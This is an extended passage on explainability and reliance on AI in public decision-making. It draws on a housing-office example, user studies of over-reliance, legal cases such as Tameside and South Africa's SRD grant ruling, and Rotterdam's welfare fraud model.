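Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites. People solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, where people could see the way out, explanations made little difference. In hard mazes, people followed wrong answers less often when an explanation showed the AI's route, because they could find where it went through a wall.

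In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found both a benefit and a harm from the same kind of explanation. They compared a diagram of a language model's reasoning with a text containing the same statements. The diagram put each statement in a box and used lines to show which statements supported or contradicted each other. The 204 participants each answered 15 questions and could change their answers after reading the reasoning, which supported a wrong answer in five of the questions. Half of the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have visited a park, and the other half completed visual patterns.

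| Diagram compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | 14 percentage points less often | No significant difference |
| Rejected a right answer | No significant difference | 19 points more often |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Satisfaction | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

In the verbal puzzles, each box contained a claim that readers could compare with the question, which made false steps easy to notice. The benefit came entirely from the hard questions, where people followed wrong answers 20 points less often. In the visual task, the diagram described shapes in words, and checking was harder because readers had to match those words to the picture.

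People preferred the diagram for the visual patterns, where it made their decisions worse, and disliked it for the verbal puzzles, where it helped. One participant complained that after a single mistake "it's hard to follow the logic". The diagram probably helped partly because people noticed such mistakes, even though noticing them was frustrating. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the worse format for both tasks.

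A refused tenant's file is closer to the verbal puzzles, because an official who reads "arrears: three months, limit: two months" can check both claims against the documents. But this check can't reveal errors caused by information the explanation leaves out. A new job that was missing from the network's input won't appear among its reasons, which is why the official's note in the housing example lists what the program wasn't given.

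### Deciding first, and other changes to the procedure

Some remedies keep the explanation the same and change how people receive the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an answer. One version asks for the person's own decision before showing the AI's recommendation. Others make people wait for the recommendation or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most.

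The police experiment shows a drawback of having officials decide before they see the recommendation. People trust advice that fits their own view, so an official who has already written "approve" may resist a recommendation to refuse, even when it is right. Because the office now has a first judgment for every case, it can record how often officials wrongly follow a recommendation and how often they wrongly reject one. If officials seldom change a wrong first decision when the recommendation is right, the procedure has led them to rely on recommendations too little instead of too much.

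Deciding first and checking also take effort, which some people enjoy more than others. Wang and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy thinking hard. In the verbal puzzles, only those who scored high on this scale followed wrong answers significantly less often with the diagram, and they rated it less useful and less satisfying than text. Across both tasks, diagrams also made these participants more likely to reject right answers. An office can't choose its officials by this trait, but it can keep the check short enough for people who don't enjoy the effort.

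A simpler option is a disclaimer that stays on the screen. Marusich and colleagues describe a comparison by Bo and colleagues (2025) in which this tended to help people rely on a language model more appropriately. Other interventions could reduce over-reliance but slowed decisions.

Telling people how uncertain a recommendation is has mixed results, which seem to depend on how the uncertainty is presented. The nurses and ward managers misread a shaded band. In a skin cancer screening task by Cao and colleagues, which Rollwagen and colleagues cite, showing uncertainty as frequencies helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately. This supports using frequencies in the official's note, although skin cancer screening is a different task.

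Explanations can also help people judge their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions for money and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at assessing themselves, and so delegated more often and more effectively. This explanation came before the work began and covered the whole system, so nobody could mistake it for an argument for a particular answer. A housing office could use the same approach in training by showing officials which kinds of tenant the network performs poorly on before they see any recommendations.

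### Running a test in an office

To test its note, the housing office could randomly assign officials to see the recommendation with or without the note. In past cases, the office knows the outcome only for tenants who got a plan. Staff can avoid this problem by copying old files and planting errors in the data sent to the network, such as three months of arrears when the ledger shows two. If the error turns an approval into a refusal, the office knows that the recommendation rests on a false figure without waiting to see whether the tenant pays.

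The files need a realistic mix of right and wrong recommendations. If officials learn that half of the files contain an error, they will check far more than they would in their normal work. The office should also tell officials afterwards which files it altered.

How many decisions the test needs depends on the size of the difference it has to find. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for each group is

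n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, an office needs about 900 decisions in each group, which is more than most offices can collect. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 50% to 80%, as in the invented table, it needs only 36 wrong recommendations in each group, or 180 files in each group if one in five recommendations is wrong. Both figures are minimums because decisions by the same official tend to be similar.

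A small office may therefore be able to find out whether its note makes officials accept wrong advice, even though it can't prove that the note improves accuracy overall. It can run an even smaller test of the tenant's letter by giving volunteers a version with one wrong figure, along with the documents that contradict it, and counting how many notice the error.

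## Using an explanation to challenge a recommendation

A tenant who finds a wrong figure in the refusal letter can dispute it by taking a bank statement to the office. If every figure is right and the refusal still seems wrong, the tenant, or someone helping them, may ask for an explanation of the recommendation and look for something absurd in it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an absurdity is not enough to get a decision reversed, and they describe what would be enough.

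### Wrong about the tenant or wrong given the evidence

A refusal is wrong about the person if the tenant would have kept to a payment plan. It is wrong given the evidence if accurate information about the tenant, properly weighed, puts the chance of keeping to a plan above the office's threshold.

| Standard | Approve when |
|---|---|
| Right about the person | y = 1 |
| Right given the evidence | p(x) > τ |
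| What the model recommends | p̂(x̃) > τ |

Here y is 1 if the tenant would keep to a plan and 0 if not, p(x) is the true probability that y = 1 for people with facts x, and τ is the threshold. The model has only an estimate p̂ and the recorded facts x̃, and either can be wrong.

Suppose that 38 of every 100 tenants with the same figures as the refused tenant would keep to a plan. Because 38% is below the threshold, refusing all 100 is right given the evidence, even though it is mistaken about 38 of them. An office that sets a threshold accepts such errors. The refused tenant may well be one of the 38, but can't show it with three figures that all 100 share.

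Both standards are the office's own. A tenant could also object that a threshold of 0.5 is too strict, or that the model discriminates, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside. They hold the office to its own standards because most disputes never reach a court, and an office that takes its rules seriously should concede when someone shows that it has broken them.

### Why an absurd explanation doesn't prove the refusal wrong

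Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on old German credit records and looked for the refused applicant whose application needed the smallest change to be approved. This person had asked for 1,344 marks and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. The applicant could argue that the refusal was a mistake, because a difference of 38 marks shouldn't change the answer and asking for more money shouldn't help. But the bank could reply that it should have refused the larger loan too.

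Their first theorem generalises this reply. It assumes the applicant's intuition is correct, so the refused applicant and the very similar neighbour who was approved deserve the same decision, given the evidence. If both deserve approval, the model was wrong to refuse the applicant, and if both deserve refusal, it was wrong to approve the neighbour. The model has therefore made a mistake about one of them, but the argument doesn't show which.

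They add a hypothetical case in which the refusal is right. Each applicant has one feature, a number x between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying. The bank approves when the model's estimate of that chance is above 0.5. The model is badly wrong, because it estimates 2x when x is at most 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is higher. The first two rows below follow their counterexample, and the last two apply the same model to stronger applicants.

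| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Decision | Right given the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | No |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | No |

Both applicants can point to an approved neighbour. The bank was right to refuse the applicant at 0.20, whose neighbour at 0.26 was lucky, but wrong to refuse the applicant at 0.80, whose neighbour was at 0.74. Both applicants can learn from a counterfactual that someone very similar would have succeeded, but not whether the mistake was the refusal or the approval.

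The intuition can also fail. Every threshold separates some people who are almost alike, sometimes for a good reason. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old applicant and approve an 18-year-old, because only the older one can legally take on the debt.

A conflict with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model around one person, proves even less. In the constructed case, an applicant at 0.60 would see a negative weight for x, although applicants with a higher x are more likely to repay. The estimates in that region are wrong, but the bank makes the right decision about everyone within 0.1 of this applicant.

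Anchors are short rules under which a model nearly always gives the same output for similar cases. One anchor from the credit records combined the state of the applicant's checking account with a loan term of more than 31 months. The model refused all 83 people in the training records who fit this anchor. An applicant might know a reason to approve some of them, such as their savings. If the reason is sound and applies to enough of the people who fit the anchor, the model must be wrong about some of them, but not necessarily about the applicant.

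How much this argument matters depends on whether the applicant wants a review or a reversal. Huang and Grote's test of contestability requires only enough information to start a review, not enough to reverse the decision. The case of the 38 marks should pass this test. If a bank's model rates a larger loan more favourably than a smaller one, the bank has good reason to have somebody read the file, even if that person then confirms the refusal.

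### Correcting the record

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts that the model never received.

The simplest way to challenge a recommendation is to show that the data is wrong. If the tenant proves that they were two months in arrears, not three, the recommendation changes to approval. This argument assumes that the model is right whenever its inputs are correct, and an office could dispute that only by doubting the model it relies on.

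A correction has to change the recommendation to have this force, and small corrections may do so only in combination:

| What the tenant proves | z | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income was €2,300, not €2,000 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| Time at the address was 15 months, not 12 | −0.25 | 0.44 | Refuse |
| Both of these | 0.05 | 0.51 | Approve |
| Arrears were two months, not three | 1 | 0.73 | Approve |

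If an official checked only the income, found that it made no difference and closed the case, they would miss the approval in the third row. The tenant should therefore check the whole record before asking the office to run the network again. People often can't check the whole record because they know only what they entered themselves. A lender may also hold a duplicated entry in their credit history, or a court record about somebody else with the same name.

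### When equally good models disagree

An office can measure predictive multiplicity for one tenant by retraining its network with different arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. For example, it might train ten equally accurate networks and find that seven recommend refusing the tenant and three recommend approval.

If approval is right given the evidence, seven of the ten are wrong. If refusal is right, three are wrong. Nobody needs to know which it is to conclude that a model drawn at random from this process is wrong about the tenant at an estimated rate of at least 30%:

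estimated error rate ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

The result assumes that the tenant's data are correct and that the model in use is a random draw, so that the office has no good reason to think it better than the others. The comparison models must also be produced and selected without reference to the tenant's case, or either side could pick models that favor it. Ten models give only a rough estimate. With three approvals out of ten, the true share of models that would approve could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

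The 30% describes the training process, not this particular refusal. If the evidence supports refusal, the three approving models are wrong and the refusal stands. A tenant whom seven models approve and three refuse has the same 30%, and hardly anyone would want the office to cancel that tenant's plan. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the grounds for reversal, but a split like this seems a better reason for an official to decide the case afresh than for automatic approval.

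It helps to see each model's score as well as its vote. If all ten scores fall between 0.45 and 0.55, the models consistently rate the case as borderline. If the scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, the past records contain little information about tenants like this one, which is a stronger reason not to rely on any of the models.

### Facts the model never had

A school's software flags a student's essay as the work of an AI. The student responds with drafts, handwritten notes and a version history that show how the text developed. The accusation may have been reasonable given the essay alone and still be unreasonable once the school has seen this material, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Such evidence shows that the model had too little information, not that it processed the essay incorrectly.

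They support it with the principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence, and prove that adding facts never increases the expected number of decisions that are wrong about the person. The proof assumes ideal predictions both with and without the extra facts. No real office has these, and it usually has no model for the new facts. The network can't recalculate for the tenant with a job starting next month, because it has no input for future jobs. The tenant has to explain to the official why the job makes a payment plan more likely to succeed, and the outcome depends on negotiation between them.

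The student is in a better position than the tenant because drafts are evidence about something that has already happened, while the tenant's new job is evidence about the future. If the tenant is refused, nobody will find out whether they would have kept to the plan. Some mistakes leave no evidence at all, and Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a borrower who showed every sign of being unable to repay but would later have won the lottery.

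### Where counterfactuals help and where they miss

Discrimination is the clearest case in which a counterfactual can support a challenge by itself. An applicant who is told "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can challenge the decision without arguing about their true chances, because the employer wasn't entitled to use race. The argument about neighbours therefore doesn't weaken this challenge.

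Many challenges need more than a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. Behm would have needed to know that a better test result would have brought him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the poor result and didn't affect his work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point, but another applicant with the same test result and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

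The person may also never receive the relevant counterfactual. A model might reject a Black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but accepted as a white man. Testing race and gender separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 possible combinations of changes. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send can pick a harmless one. Software usually looks for the smallest change, which isn't necessarily the one that matters. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that exposes a forbidden reason, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

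Counterfactuals are less useful when the model's general pattern doesn't fit the person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan, and explains that a non-vegan would have had a lower risk. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to identify which pattern to dispute, but only if he knows enough about diet, iron and his illness to see the flaw. His diagnosis should change the prediction, and Freiesleben and colleagues would call it overruling evidence.

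A counterfactual can also miss a clerical error, such as the late-booked payment in the tenant's case.

### Letting people question the model

Both papers propose what-if access, which lets people submit altered versions of their own case and see the result. Huang and Grote would allow a limited number of questions, so that Behm could test the personality score, then his race, then both. They would also provide a case worker to help and a model card, which is a short public document on how the model performs. Their version of the card would also list the features the model relies on most. They compare the applicant to a patient with a headache, who knows every detail of their own life but not which detail a doctor would ask about. They leave open whether someone with five questions should test the most likely suspicion first or spread the questions over different kinds of features.

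What-if access covers only the model's inputs. The refused tenant can test how the housing network's recommendation would change with two months of arrears, but not with the new job or a different nationality. With a language model that reads the whole file, the tenant could change a surname or remove a remark, but each test would take several runs.

Such access has costs, and their size depends on the system:

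- **Gaming.** Someone who learns which figures matter may present them differently next time. This helps little in challenging a past refusal, since the office will want proof of the true figures. The risk is greater where facts are hard to verify. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit such knowledge, so it could widen inequality.
- **Trade secrets.** Exact scores reveal a lot. The tenant can undo the sigmoid and recover z, and near this tenant the network has three slopes and one constant. The tenant's own score and three well-chosen others are therefore enough to reconstruct the formula. Answering only "approve" or "refuse" would give away much less.
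- **Privacy.** Enough answers may let an outsider infer sensitive information. Protective methods exist, but they work only if the number of questions is limited, which also limits the chance of finding the mistake.
- **Burden.** The person has to suspect an error, choose the questions, gather proof and argue the case, often soon after losing a benefit or a loan. Case workers relieve some of this, at the institution's expense.

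Critics also object that nobody demands this much openness from human decision-makers. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that the right to contest a decision means little without the evidence to use it, and that an institution that can't provide this evidence should ask whether to automate the decision at all. Their answer is persuasive for the housing office, where three verifiable inputs make every item on the list easy to manage. It is weaker for a fraud detection model that people would have strong reasons to evade. In that case, an independent reviewer could ask the questions on the person's behalf.

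Huang and Grote assume that no human takes part in the decision. When an official decides, a tenant who proves that the recommendation was wrong must still answer the claim that the official had other reasons. The official's written reasons, if the office keeps them, matter as much as the model's output in such cases.

### The South African relief grant

A person can win a single case without changing the system that produced the mistake. In South Africa, two organisations challenged the rules for a whole benefit, the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23) a month for adults with little or no income. The social security agency accepted applications only online and checked them automatically against government databases and applicants' bank accounts. The system matched records and did not use a neural network, but the challenge was based on wrong data and missing facts, which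 can cause any model to fail.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the organisations. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date and still listed people who were no longer active there. The bank check treated every deposit as income, so anyone who received more than R624 in a month failed it, even if the money was for another purpose or belonged to a relative who shared the account. The judge agreed with the social security agency's own reports, which had called this check a "blunt instrument".

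A refused applicant could appeal, but the rules barred any evidence that had not been in the original application. An explanation such as "your deposits came to R900 and the limit is R624" would have been faithful and easy to understand. The applicant would have known exactly what to prove but could not have submitted the proof. The government conceded that this appeal process was too narrow.

The court declared the online-only rule, the two automated checks and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. It lifted the ban by deleting the word "not" from the regulation. It also held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and ordered the government to plan increases to the grant and the income limit. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes that automated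 decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring against constitutional requirements.

No explanation of a single refusal could have supplied this evidence. It included sworn statements from many applicants, the government's admissions, and its estimate that 18.3 million people qualified, when it had budgeted for 10.5 million. The judge concluded that the checks served to keep eligible people out and save money. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but new rules also lowered the income limit that April, so the automated checks can't account for the whole drop.

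Twala (2025) later gave the government leave to appeal. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the organisations cited a 33% error rate in the database checks and the rejection of 99% of appeals before that court. The high rejection rate is poor evidence that nearly all the refusals were correct when people could not submit the facts that would have shown a mistake.

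The Treasury has argued that the bank check is the most reliable proof of income for a grant of this size, and that a wider appeal process would deal with wrongful refusals. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. They reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government is delaying the policy meant to replace it until the court rules.

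## Deciding whether to rely on a recommendation that cannot be fully explained

The official who signs the letter can stop a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it, whereas courts deal with it afterwards. The official has to decide how far to rely on the network, usually with only a partial account of how it produced the score, which might include an attribution, a tested counterfactual and the supplier's accuracy figures.

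### The duty to inquire

The leading English case on what officials must find out before they decide began in 1976, when a newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep the grammar schools that its predecessors had planned to abolish. The council had less than three months to select pupils for about 240 places, and teachers' unions had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

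The House of Lords ruled against the minister in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). Lord Diplock said that a court must check whether a minister asked "the right question" and took reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Here the question was whether the union threat made it unreasonable to go ahead. Nothing showed that the minister had considered whether head teachers would keep refusing once they knew the government wouldn't stop the council.

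Huq extends this duty to AI systems whose output materially influences a decision. The housing office would then have to check the tenant's arrears and also find out whether the network suits this kind of decision and how often it is wrong. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the score. A caseworker can't test a network while handling cases, so in practice the office would have to test it and give its officials the results.

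The High Court held in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, that this duty requires an authority to take only reasonable steps and lets it choose how to inquire. A court can't intervene just because it would have inquired further. It can do so only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. An office that obtained a modest but relevant study of its network would probably meet this standard. The risk of failing it would be much greater if the office had bought a network tested only on credit card customers and asked nothing about tenants.

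Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests that courts review decisions more closely when the use of AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can already demand more, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. The disagreement matters most in intermediate cases, such as when an office has tested its network on tenants in general but never on new tenants. Under Huq's approach, a new tenant challenging a decision would still have to show that this gap in testing made the decision irrational. That approach needs no change in the law but leaves the office a lot of room to decide how much testing is enough.

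Some authorities appear to have tested too little. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how much they discriminate. Buyers may also struggle to get this information. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations are often badly placed to identify the risks.

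### What the person signing should have considered

*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, lists four matters that courts should expect a human decision-maker to have considered. The right-hand column applies them to the housing network.

| Matter to consider | Question for the housing official |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose | Why should years at an address count towards a payment plan? |
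| How accurate the system is in live use | How many tenants have kept to their plans since the office began using it? |
| How important the factors outside the system are | Does the tenant's letter mention a new job or an illness? |
| How uncertain the causal links are | Do short tenancies make plans fail, or do they merely go with something else that does? |

An official can work through all four without knowing the network's weights. Sales adds that using such a system may be lawful if the official exercises real oversight, and describes that oversight much as the EU guidance on human involvement does. An official who follows every score may be leaving the decision to the network, which the law generally doesn't allow when Parliament has given the discretion to a person.

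Crick (2026) points out in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer needs practical power to act on an independent judgment within the time available. An official with 200 files to sign in an afternoon does not have that power, even if the job description grants it.

### A good record without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because experience and trials showed it helped. On this view, an official may rely on an opaque network if careful testing shows it is accurate for the task, and requiring an explanation could mean giving up accuracy that protects people.

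Huang and Grote describe the reasoning behind this position. If the test cases are numerous and resemble the cases the model will be used on, its error rate on them is a good estimate of its future error rate, even if no one understands how the model works.

A good record supports relying on the network only if new cases resemble past ones, and they may not. Suppose most of the office's past tenants had lived at their addresses for many years. The network's odd subtraction of years from months would have had almost no effect, because h2 is zero whenever the years exceed the months of arrears. If the office then opens a new estate, a tenant there who earns €2,000, owes three months and moved in six months ago gets z = −1 and a refusal, while a tenant of ten years with the same income and debt gets z = 1.5 and an approval. The network's record was good because few past tenants were like the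 newer one.

People who defend relying on the track record can answer that the office should have tested the network on new tenants, or installed software that flags unfamiliar cases. Huang and Grote cite the view that explanations are a sanity check and that such measures are more efficient. That seems right, but somebody has to suspect that time at the address matters before they can test for it, and an official who has read the formula knows which test to ask for.

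The comparison with medicine also fails because a patient can usually decline a drug, while a tenant can't take their request to a different housing office.

### Reasons a person can use

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) starts from institutions that people cannot leave. She bases a moral right to explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to plan around an institution's rules and to speak up for oneself when it makes a decision. For example, someone arrested without learning the rules or the charge could not have avoided the arrest by following the rules, and cannot appeal it.

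The right covers causal explanations of how the rules led to the outcome and normative explanations of what justifies the rules. The housing office can give the tenant a causal explanation using the recorded figures and a tested counterfactual. A normative explanation is harder to give because the office can defend counting arrears against a tenant but cannot defend subtracting years from months. Even if a network is accurate and its workings are fully explained, the office could therefore be unable to give the tenant the justification that Vredenburgh thinks is owed.

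Critics doubt that a right to an explanation is achievable. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes matter.

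Critics see a double standard here, as they do with what-if access, because nobody demands this much openness from human decision-makers. Officials can be tired, prejudiced or mistaken about their own motives. Sales notes that English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons.

One reason to ask more of a network than of an official is that a network's flaws can affect more people. An official who distrusts newcomers harms those whose cases they handle, while a network with the same flaw harms every newcomer who applies. A colleague or an appeal panel can also question the official about a particular case. The charge of a double standard still applies to anyone who demands a complete causal account from a network but accepts "I had a bad feeling" from a person. That inconsistency is better fixed by asking officials for better reasons than by asking nothing of the network.

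### Assurance from people who can check

Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argued in 2025 that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical training and knowledge of the field, which a public body can't expect of everyone it deals with. In the resulting division of labour that Huang and Grote describe, experts document, test, audit and monitor the model, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so properly. People similarly rely on science without repeating the experiments.

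Assurance about the whole system also suits an official, who can't audit a network but can read an auditor's findings. It doesn't, however, help a tenant whose arrears the office recorded wrongly, because the system's average accuracy doesn't show whether that entry is correct.

Experts may also fail to resolve a dispute over an algorithm. In *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) agree that most people lack the expertise to judge an explanation, but add that experts make disputable choices when they explain algorithms. They discuss SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from several public agencies to look for fraud and marked whole neighbourhoods as suspicious. Officials could have explained, at least up to a point, how it selected people. But the public objected to the approach itself because it made anybody a potential suspect, and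 an audit of the system's accuracy would not have answered that objection. A court in The Hague later prohibited SyRI on human rights grounds. De Bruijn and colleagues suggest involving affected groups in the decisions and comparing competing algorithms, which would at least make the experts' choices visible.

### Legal reasons in place of model internals

The reasons in a judgment determine whether a judge's decision is sound, however the judge first arrived at it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, draws the same distinction between discovering an answer and justifying it when discussing credit scoring. An applicant might learn that their age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. That describes the model, but it doesn't establish that the lender was entitled to consider age. EU consumer credit law limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information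 about the person's finances, so a justification would have to connect the refusal to that rule. Górski would keep technical explanations but interpret the right to explanation as also covering the legal justification.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe software that could present such reasons as competing arguments. A past case becomes two rules that allow exceptions, one favouring each side, and a third rule that decides which of them prevails. For the housing office, these might be:

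1. A tenant who owes more than two months' rent should not get a plan.
2. A tenant with a confirmed new job should get one.
3. If both rules apply, the second prevails when the new wage covers the rent and the instalments.

A tenant could dispute any of these rules, or show that the third applies. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that this approach still needs testing in real courts.

Good legal reasons can conceal a bad decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) raises the possibility that predictive AI will supply recommendations for overworked officials to rubber-stamp, and that generative AI will write the reasons. The letter could then cite the arrears rule correctly even though the recommendation depended on the tenant's surname. Courts already resist new reasons that a decision-maker produces after a challenge. Sales wants them to be careful with late explanations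 of automated decisions too, especially if the responsible official can't personally explain the result.

Legal reasons are therefore enough only if they determined the decision. An official can test this by asking whether the reasons would still support refusal if the score were missing from the file. If they wouldn't, the refusal depends on the score, and the official needs evidence that the score is reliable enough to justify it.

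### Rotterdam's fraud model

All four positions concern the model or the reasons for a decision, but much can go wrong elsewhere. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that Rotterdam once used to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The model was a large combination of decision trees, not a neural network, and its 315 features included age and missed appointments. In 2019 the city used it to start 22% of its fraud investigations. The city stopped using it in 2021, when it was still officially a pilot. Journalists later found that it had performed poorly and had selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

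Buszydlik and colleagues used public documents to map the people and procedures around the model, and identified five hazards. They then asked whether explanations could reduce each hazard, assuming the explanations were faithful and meaningful.

| Hazard | What happened or could happen in Rotterdam | Could explaining the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Staff had chosen whom to investigate in the past, so the training data may have overrepresented some groups | Very little, because people must judge which data are fit to use |
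| Misread scores | Staff received no reasons with the scores and could not easily spot bias | Yes, in part |
| Secrecy | The city did not tell people that a model had selected them | No, the city has to tell them |
| Late complaints | People who depend on benefits for basic needs may be afraid to complain | Yes, in part, with help from a person |
| Repeated investigations | The city investigated some people several times while it used the model | No, staff have to check earlier results |

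Even the two hazards that explanations could reduce would have been difficult to reduce in this case. One method for finding counterfactuals produced some that changed as many as 70 features, and such a counterfactual is useless to a welfare recipient. The 315 features also form 49,455 pairs, too many for staff to check for unexpected combinations. A readable model of the kind Rudin recommends would not have solved this by itself, because few people could follow even a simple formula with 315 terms.

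Having experts also did not guarantee that anyone used their work. Rotterdam had built tools to measure whether the model treated groups differently, but the model's operators never actively applied them. One department had built the model for another, and it was unclear who was responsible for the whole system.

The study covers one case and relied on documents, without observing the staff. Its most useful lesson for an official is that if someone's circumstances stay the same, the model will keep giving them a similar score, even after an investigation has cleared them. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would list the same features each time. The remedy is for the procedure to tell staff to look up the last investigation before starting another.

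### Before signing

An official should ask for the error rate on cases similar to the one being decided, because a network can be accurate overall but unreliable for some kinds of cases. Suppose the housing network was right about 82% of 1,000 past tenants. Among the 50 who had recently moved in and owed at least three months, it was right about 28, or 56%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 69%, so the network may be no better than a coin toss for tenants like the one refused. "We don't know" is also a useful answer, because it means nobody has shown that the recommendation is reliable in such cases.

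The official should then find out what information the network was not given. The official can find the tenant's letter, the cause of the arrears and any late payment in the file or by making a telephone call. If any of these would matter to a sensible colleague, the score is not enough to decide the case.

It also matters who checked the network, which version they tested, whose records they used, and whether they were free to report bad results. A supplier's test on another city's tenants is some evidence, but an independent test on the office's own recent cases is much better. An official can reasonably ask to see the findings instead of a certificate.

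The consequences of a mistake determine how much reliability is enough. Let p be the chance that the tenant would keep to a plan, W the harm of refusing a tenant who would have kept to it, and K the harm of a plan that fails. Approval does less expected harm when pW is greater than (1 − p)K, which means

p > K / (K + W)

The office's threshold of 0.5 treats the two harms as equal. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful approval, perhaps because it leads to eviction, the threshold falls to one third. The refused tenant's score of 0.38 would then favour approval, provided the office has checked that its scores match real outcomes. An official who thinks the threshold is wrong for everyone should raise this with whoever set it, because if officials used their own thresholds, tenants would be treated differently depending on who handled their file. If refusal would do a particular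 tenant unusual harm, the official should consider that case individually.

Sometimes the official should refuse to use the recommendation at all:

- A figure it relies on is wrong or in dispute, and nobody has rerun the network with the right one.
- Nobody can produce error rates for similar cases, and a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.
- A test shows that the result depends on something the office may not consider, such as nationality.
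- The law asks for a judgment the network was not built to make, such as whether someone is "of good character", an example Sales gives.
- The official has no time to read the file or no authority to disagree.

An official who refuses to use the recommendation may still deny the request. The official decides from the ledger, the letter and the office's published criteria, and records why they set the score aside. In the last situation on the list, the official can't decide this way either, and should tell a manager before signing anything.
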